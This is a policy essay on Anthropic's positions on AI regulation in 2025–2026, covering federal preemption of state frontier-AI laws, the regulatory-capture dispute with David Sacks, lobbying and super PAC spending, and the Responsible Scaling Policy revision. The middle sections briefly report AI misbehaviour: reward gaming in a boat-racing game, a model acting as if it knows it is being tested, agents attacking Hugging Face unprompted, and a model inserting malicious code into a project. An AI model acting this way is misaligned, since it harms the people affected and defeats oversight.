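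The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, adds that small companies can't easily keep a product out of one state or pass the cost on to customers. It also argues that some state bills are unconstitutional. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have long inferred from this that a state may not burden that trade excessively, even when Congress hasn't acted. This argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California pork law whose costs fell mostly on farmers in other states.

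The complaint that the frontier laws burden small firms is weak, because the laws' main duties apply only to very large companies. Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and proposed an early version of it. The laws could still affect an exempt start-up indirectly, for example if a developer raised its prices to cover the cost of an audit, but the effect would be small.

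The complaint is much stronger against laws on how businesses use AI. Colorado's original act applied to companies that used AI systems as well as those that built them, and a small company might have to follow several such laws at once. The moratorium would have freed it from most of them, but the preemption Anthropic accepts would not, because Anthropic's concern is catastrophic risk and the preemption covers only frontier safety. It would directly benefit Anthropic and a handful of large rivals. A start-up owner and Anthropic can therefore both ask for "a federal standard" and want quite different things.

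### Anthropic's conditions for preemption

In his October 2025 statement, Amodei said that a uniform federal approach was better than a patchwork of state laws, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He therefore treated SB 53 as a second-best measure that was available immediately. When the law was about to take effect, Anthropic still wanted a federal transparency framework "to ensure consistency across the country". Supporting a state law while preferring federal rules is consistent, but anyone who takes this position must eventually say which federal rules are good enough to replace the state ones.

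In 2025 Anthropic supported a disclosure law. By the company's own later standards, such a law would have been too weak to justify preempting the states. If Congress had passed one that summer and barred states from going further, Illinois could not have required audits, and no state could have acted when Anthropic called disclosure insufficient in June 2026.

Anthropic set much stricter terms that June. It wrote in its Advanced AI Framework that Congress should not preempt state law unless a federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the framework, and that states should keep full authority to legislate until then. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) contrasted this position with Trump's request that Congress override state rules.

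Anthropic wants even a strong federal law to preempt state law only on the specific functions that Congress chose to take over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or licensing evaluators. States could still regulate child safety and consumer protection. Courts sometimes find that Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law, and the statute would rule this out. Judges would resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states. Complying with the federal law would not protect a developer from lawsuits. If a model that had passed its federal evaluation contributed to a disaster, the victims could still sue in a state court.

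This last condition is a real concession, because companies often want preemption partly to escape such lawsuits. The main condition is ambiguous, because the framework gives legislators a range of options for stopping dangerous models and suggests they could begin with a "lighter-touch" version. A bill with only the mildest option might follow the framework and still fall short of its "strongest measures", so Anthropic could plausibly accept or reject it.

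The company's conduct since then has been mixed. Critics objected to how its October draft bill treated state law, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise that part. In November Amodei went beyond the June terms by asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed in most areas. This gives up much of the consistency Anthropic had wanted, since states could still add different requirements.

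### The terms before Congress

The House's leading bill has moved in the same direction. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that combined federal duties on catastrophic risk with a three-year bar on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Three years is much shorter than ten, but still longer than the year or two Amodei expected before powerful AI arrived. By his argument, the federal duties therefore mattered more than the length of the bar.

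The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, was more precise. It would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate businesses that use AI. The bill's limited scope resembles the "surgical" preemption Anthropic had asked for, but the three areas it closed to new state obligations are exactly those on which California, New York and Illinois had legislated.

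Trahan's November revision instead proposes "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves this version's chances there, but any bill still needs to pass the Senate and get the president's signature.

Broadband Breakfast noted that a federal floor creates a practical problem because someone has to decide whether a state law is more protective. That could be hard to decide for the Illinois audit. The auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the state's requirements, while the evaluator in Anthropic's framework would judge the risk from the developer's models, so neither review is simply stricter than the other. If Congress does not say whether a state may require both, the courts will have to decide, and a developer could spend years arguing that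 it has to undergo only one.

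## The charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's support for state laws led to the best-known attack on its motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of frightening the public to get rules that would suit it. Other critics say Anthropic has helped make the rules too weak.

### The dispute of October 2025

The dispute began with a speech by Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who then led its policy work. He published the text on 13 October as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes or a lampshade. With AI, Clark said, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He said he was "deeply afraid".

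One of Clark's reasons was an experiment from 2016, when he and Amodei worked at OpenAI. An AI agent learning a boat-racing game found it could score more by circling through the same barrel than by finishing the race, even though it kept setting itself on fire. Clark argued that language models have the same problem, because developers still reward a rough measure of what they want. He added that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes acted as if it knew it was a tool, and that AI was already writing parts of the software used to build its successors.

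Clark's policy request was mild by comparison. He wanted the public to force AI companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misalignment. But he also said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which readers who already distrusted Anthropic could take as a confession. He was arguing that a crisis was coming and that governments should have disclosure rules in place first.

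Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things and had backed California's SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He compared disclosure to the labels on food and medicine. He also argued that modest rules now could prevent a harsh reaction later, like the one he thought had held back nuclear power.

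Others soon took sides. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and acknowledged that his venture capital firm had invested in it. Sacks, also a venture capitalist, responded by attacking Hoffman's political donations.

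On 21 October Amodei published a statement that answered Sacks without naming him. Much of it described Anthropic's good relations with the administration. Anthropic had a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Defense Department, was offering Claude to federal agencies for $1, and had praised President Trump's AI Action Plan. Amodei wrote that the company had disagreed with only one provision of the president's budget bill, the moratorium on state AI laws. He said that SB 53 spared smaller companies and that harming start-ups would make no sense, because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

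These facts are mostly right but a little selective. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed much of the plan but also called for further steps, including strict export controls and disclosure standards. SB 53 exempts smaller companies from most, but not all, of its duties. The argument about customers is reasonable, though a supplier can also compete with the businesses that buy from it, as Anthropic does with start-ups that sell coding tools.

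### What regulatory capture means

The idea of regulatory capture comes mainly from George Stigler, a Chicago economist, who argued in 1971 that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in that article, although people now associate it with him.

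Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state: direct subsidies, barriers to new competitors, control over substitutes and complements, and help with fixing prices. One of his examples was the truck weight limits that American states set in the 1930s. Heavy trucks did damage roads, but Stigler found that the limits also reflected the threat that trucking posed to railways. A rule can serve a real public purpose even if a company that profits from it influenced some of its details.

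Few economists now accept Stigler's claim in full. According to an essay in ProMarket, he overclaimed when he wrote that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the more moderate view of Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist. Peltzman accepted that safety rules may do good overall, but noted that large companies can bear the costs more easily. For example, small banks left the market after the American banking reforms of 2010.

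A company is lobbying whenever it asks officials for something, even a rule that serves everyone. For a rule to count as capture, it must benefit the company because of the company's influence, and it must leave the public worse off than a rule the company had not shaped. This definition does not depend on motive, since a company could sincerely persuade legislators to adopt a bad rule that happens to enrich it, or cynically lobby for a good one.

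Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* described how sincere and self-interested groups can want the same law. Lee's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* explains that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same bans because their legal competitors would close for the day. The Baptists supplied the moral argument for the bans, which the bootleggers could not make themselves.

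The details of a rule can show which group had more influence. In the late 1970s American regulators required new coal power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if the stations burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists could have got the cleaner air they wanted from a strict emissions limit, which stations could have met partly by switching fuel. Producers of high-sulphur coal needed the scrubber rule because it removed most of the reason to switch.

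Anthropic could be both Baptist and bootlegger. Of the four benefits on Stigler's list, it has not asked for a subsidy, and the size thresholds it proposes protect new competitors rather than shut them out. Its requests come closer to the other two. Chip export controls and a ban on distillation would weaken the Chinese models that customers can use instead of Claude, and a limit on the pace of development would restrict what the whole industry can produce.

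### Is the fear unfounded?

"Fear-mongering" implies that Anthropic exaggerates the danger or invents it. Anthropic probably didn't invent it. In 2016, five years before the company existed, Clark and Amodei wrote about an AI system that drove a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game instead of finishing the race. Neither had a product to protect at the time.

Anthropic could be sincere and still be wrong. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI is a tool people can keep under control without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". If so, some of Anthropic's requests would impose costs for little benefit. In October 2025 this was a respectable reply to Clark, whose evidence was largely odd behaviour in tests, much of it from Anthropic's own laboratory.

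The evidence is stronger now, and less of it comes from Anthropic. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and the UK AI Security Institute observed Claude Mythos 5 trying to insert malicious code into a real project. These events make it hard to argue that the danger Clark warned about was imaginary, though neither shows that a catastrophe is likely. The complaint that he chose frightening language is stronger. He told his audience that he was "sure it is coming to life", but he also said that neither his feelings nor his policy ideas depended on whether AI was self-aware.

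### Do the rules hurt start-ups and rivals?

Sacks's complaint about start-ups is a weak objection to the frontier laws, because their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The problem Peltzman described could still affect a company that had just reached that size. If complying with SB 53 cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of the company's revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At that rate, $5 million would be about 0.007% of its annual revenue. But training a frontier model costs far more than $5 million, so a compliance cost of that size would rarely decide whether a company entered the market.

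Large rivals are more plausible victims, since Anthropic already published most of what the disclosure laws require. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, quoted the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis as saying, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." But disclosure laws hinder Google and OpenAI only slightly, because both had similar documents and are large enough to pay easily for a few more staff.

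Chip controls would hurt rivals much more. They limit how many models Chinese companies can train and how many customers those companies can serve, and Anthropic competes with them worldwide. They could also hurt the start-ups Sacks wanted to defend, since many small companies save money by building on open-weight Chinese models. Anthropic does give up some revenue for its position on China, because it refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. Amodei called the short-term loss significant, but he did not publish a figure to compare with what the controls might be worth to the company.

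### Did Anthropic cause the state laws?

Anthropic was not "principally responsible" for the laws on frontier AI. Senator Scott Wiener first proposed SB 1047, which Anthropic resisted. He based his later bill, SB 53, on a report by the governor's experts, and Anthropic endorsed it only three weeks before it became law. Many other state AI laws deal with deepfakes, child safety or discrimination, which were never the company's main concerns.

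Anthropic says it influenced SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. It was also the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, which helped supporters answer the claim that developers could not operate under it. OpenAI did not say it could do so until after the bill had passed.

The history of SB 1047 also counts against Sacks's theory. A company that wanted to burden its competitors had a good opportunity in 2024, because the bill would have required safety protocols like the one Anthropic had already written. Anthropic asked for less regulation instead. This is some evidence against the charge that it wanted heavy rules, but critics who say Anthropic weakens rules cite the same episode as their main evidence.

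### Lobbying

Federal law requires companies to report how much they spend on lobbying in Washington and which subjects they lobby on. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent $1.97 million, compared with OpenAI's $1.2 million.

Both companies spend far less than the largest technology firms. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives Meta's total for 2025 as $26.29 million, more than eight times Anthropic's. Amazon spent $17.89 million that year, Google's parent company $13.10 million and Nvidia $4.9 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's spending in the third quarter of 2026 at $5.9 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major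 AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

The disclosures give the subject of a meeting but not what the company asked for, so a lobbyist seeking a stricter testing law and one trying to block it can file the same description. Some of the spending also has little to do with safety. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) listed defence procurement, an Energy Department science programme and AI in health care among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on.

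### Election spending

Two networks of political groups fought over AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Each included super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
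| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of a16z, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, $40 million, barred from use in candidate elections; Amodei personally, $1 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Most of these figures come from *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total for that race, $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all the primaries.

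Anthropic gave its $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors and may not make election campaigning its main activity. Many people wrongly assumed the money had gone to super PACs in the same network. After the first $20 million, in February 2026, newspapers reported that the money would pay for campaigns. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic had forbidden this, and that neither organisation had said so until Transformer asked. Federal law bars government contractors from contributing to federal campaigns, so Anthropic may have imposed the restriction as much because of the law as on principle. Anthropic (2026) stated the restriction openly when it announced its second $20 million in July.

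Restricted money can still help a campaign indirectly. If a nonprofit has to keep its election spending below half of its total, each extra dollar it spends on public education lets it spend up to one more dollar from other donors on elections. By the end of June, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The public cannot find out how much of the rest came from people with a stake in Anthropic.

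This spending achieved little. Micah Lasher, who won the New York primary, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing a Senate candidate in South Carolina, its largest outlay in a competitive general election race, and the candidate lost. Most Republicans backed by either network also lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted in October that AI money in politics was not working.

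### Research on influence

Money is only one way for a company to influence policy. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI governance for a 2024 paper on how AI companies "fine-tune" policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems governments discuss), 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned the industry's influence on academic research. The experts worried mainly that companies would bring about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others.

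The last of these worries applies to Anthropic. It has special authority on the dangers of frontier models because it builds them and publishes much of the evidence. Its campaigning encourages legislators to think about AI in terms of catastrophe, which could leave them less time for harms that interest Anthropic less. Clark conceded something similar in his speech when he said people like him should spend less time explaining their own fears and more time listening to labour groups, religious leaders and the public.

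Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) makes the broader complaint that political spending on the AI industry's scale drowns out everyone else. It counts Anthropic, OpenAI and their leading investors as one small group that gave more than $180 million to super PACs and similar organisations before the midterms. It also cites a poll in which 70% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre built nearby. The objection holds even if Anthropic is right about safety, because voters did not choose Anthropic to represent them. But if only Leading the Future had spent heavily, supporters of stricter rules would have had very little money to oppose it.

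### The opposite criticism

Some people who want stronger regulation think Anthropic gets too much credit for supporting it. Anthropic sought a weaker SB 1047, dropped liability from its 2025 proposal, and in October 2026 circulated a draft bill that might have made a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic could give a respectable reason for each change, but each also made things easier for AI developers.

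These critics and Sacks contradict each other on whether Anthropic wants strict rules or weak ones. A shrewder theory, which combines their views, is that Anthropic wants rules just strict enough to bind its rivals to what it already does. This would explain why Anthropic resisted SB 1047 and supported SB 53. It also fits the company's 2025 proposal, which would have required almost exactly the documents Anthropic was already publishing.

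The charge fits Anthropic's 2026 proposals less well. Anthropic now asks for fines, government power to stop training and continued exposure to lawsuits, which would change its own practices as well as its rivals'. Amodei's proposed waiting period would too, since it is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic observes voluntarily.

#### The 2026 revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy

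Anthropic loosened its own commitments while asking governments for stricter rules. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to stop training more capable models if it lacked the safeguards the policy required for them. The February 2026 version removed that promise. It separated the steps Anthropic would take regardless of what its competitors did from a more demanding set that it recommended for the whole industry. It also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic treats as targets rather than binding commitments.

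The revision loosened the policy but also added regular risk reports and outside review of some of them. This later allowed METR to show that Anthropic's August report had understated how much AI was speeding up research. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. That is consistent with asking for a law, which would stop everyone. But any company would say the same when a promise became hard to keep, and Anthropic had won trust for years with a promise that it dropped before keeping it required a great sacrifice. Dropping the promise should make legislators doubt every developer's voluntary commitments, including Anthropic's current ones, which strengthens the case for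 the binding rules that Anthropic wants.

#### The share listing

Anthropic began asking for slower AI development in September 2026 and sold shares to the public two months later. A reputation for responsibility can attract cautious business customers, and a warning that AI may soon be enormously powerful also gives investors reason to think it may be enormously valuable. Karpf's complaint that Anthropic was not worried enough to delay the sale is fair but limited.

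The finances point the other way on pacing itself. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had promised to spend $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, largely to expand its computing capacity. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter:

$895.4 billion / (4 × $16.96 billion) ≈ 13.2

A company with such commitments needs to grow quickly. If a law slowed the whole industry, Anthropic would still have to pay for most of the computers it had ordered. It may therefore have more to lose from pacing than a leading company usually does, but the commitments also give it a strong motive to stop supporting pacing if Congress takes the idea seriously.

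### Relations with the administration in 2026

Anthropic's relationship with the White House was already strained before Sacks's post. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* noted that Amodei had missed a White House dinner for technology executives in September 2025 and that Anthropic had refused to let federal law enforcement use Claude for domestic surveillance. Sacks denied targeting Anthropic and said it had chosen to present itself as the administration's enemy.

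In early 2026 Anthropic refused similar requests from the Pentagon, which then declared it a "supply-chain risk". Refusing would have been an odd choice for a company hoping to capture federal regulators. The $200 million agreement was small compared with Anthropic's other revenue, but the label could also drive away defence contractors, and the refusal antagonised officials whose help the company would need. But refusing may also have won Anthropic some customers and recruits.

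In June the Commerce Department's order forced Anthropic to shut down its two best models for more than two weeks. Axios called the episode an inflection point in the company's dealings with the administration because Anthropic had to negotiate quickly. By the end of September, Amodei had gone to the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence.

The administration has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. This demand is stricter than anything in SB 53, the law Sacks had blamed on Anthropic's fear-mongering. Anthropic's influence is unlikely to be the main reason, because the company had got on badly with the White House for most of the year. The attack on Hugging Face and the arrival of models that could break into well-defended networks are better explanations. The policy may still benefit Anthropic, which had already admitted its own evaluators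 by the time the deadline approached.

### Telling sincere advocacy from strategic advocacy

Most of what Anthropic does in public fits both explanations. A simple rule from probability theory helps to pick out the actions that do not:

odds of sincerity after an action = odds before × P(action if sincere) / P(action if strategic)

Suppose, for illustration, that a sincere Anthropic would have had a 90% chance of endorsing SB 53 and a strategic one an 80% chance. The endorsement would then multiply the odds that Anthropic is sincere by only about 1.1. If the chances of refusing the Pentagon were 60% and 15% respectively, the refusal would multiply those odds by four. Similarly, dropping liability from its proposals in 2025 should count somewhat against Anthropic's sincerity, since a strategic company would have been more likely to do it. But the calculation treats the two motives as alternatives.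 A company with both would sometimes accept losses for its beliefs and sometimes compromise them to avoid losses, which fits Anthropic's record fairly well.

Private documents would be more informative than further essays. The October draft bill was weaker than the framework Anthropic had published in June, and the public learned this only because Politico obtained a copy. If Anthropic published every draft and amendment it sends to legislators, outsiders could check whether its private requests match its public positions. Its response to the SAFE AI Act would also be informative, because the bill would impose liability on developers.

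The strongest evidence about Anthropic's motives would come from a change in its market position. Amodei asked for mandatory testing in 2023, when Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, so that request did not depend on being ahead. He asked for limits on the pace of development only after Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue. If a rival took a clear lead, such limits would preserve the rival's advantage, and Anthropic would stop asking for them if it had wanted them only to protect its own position.
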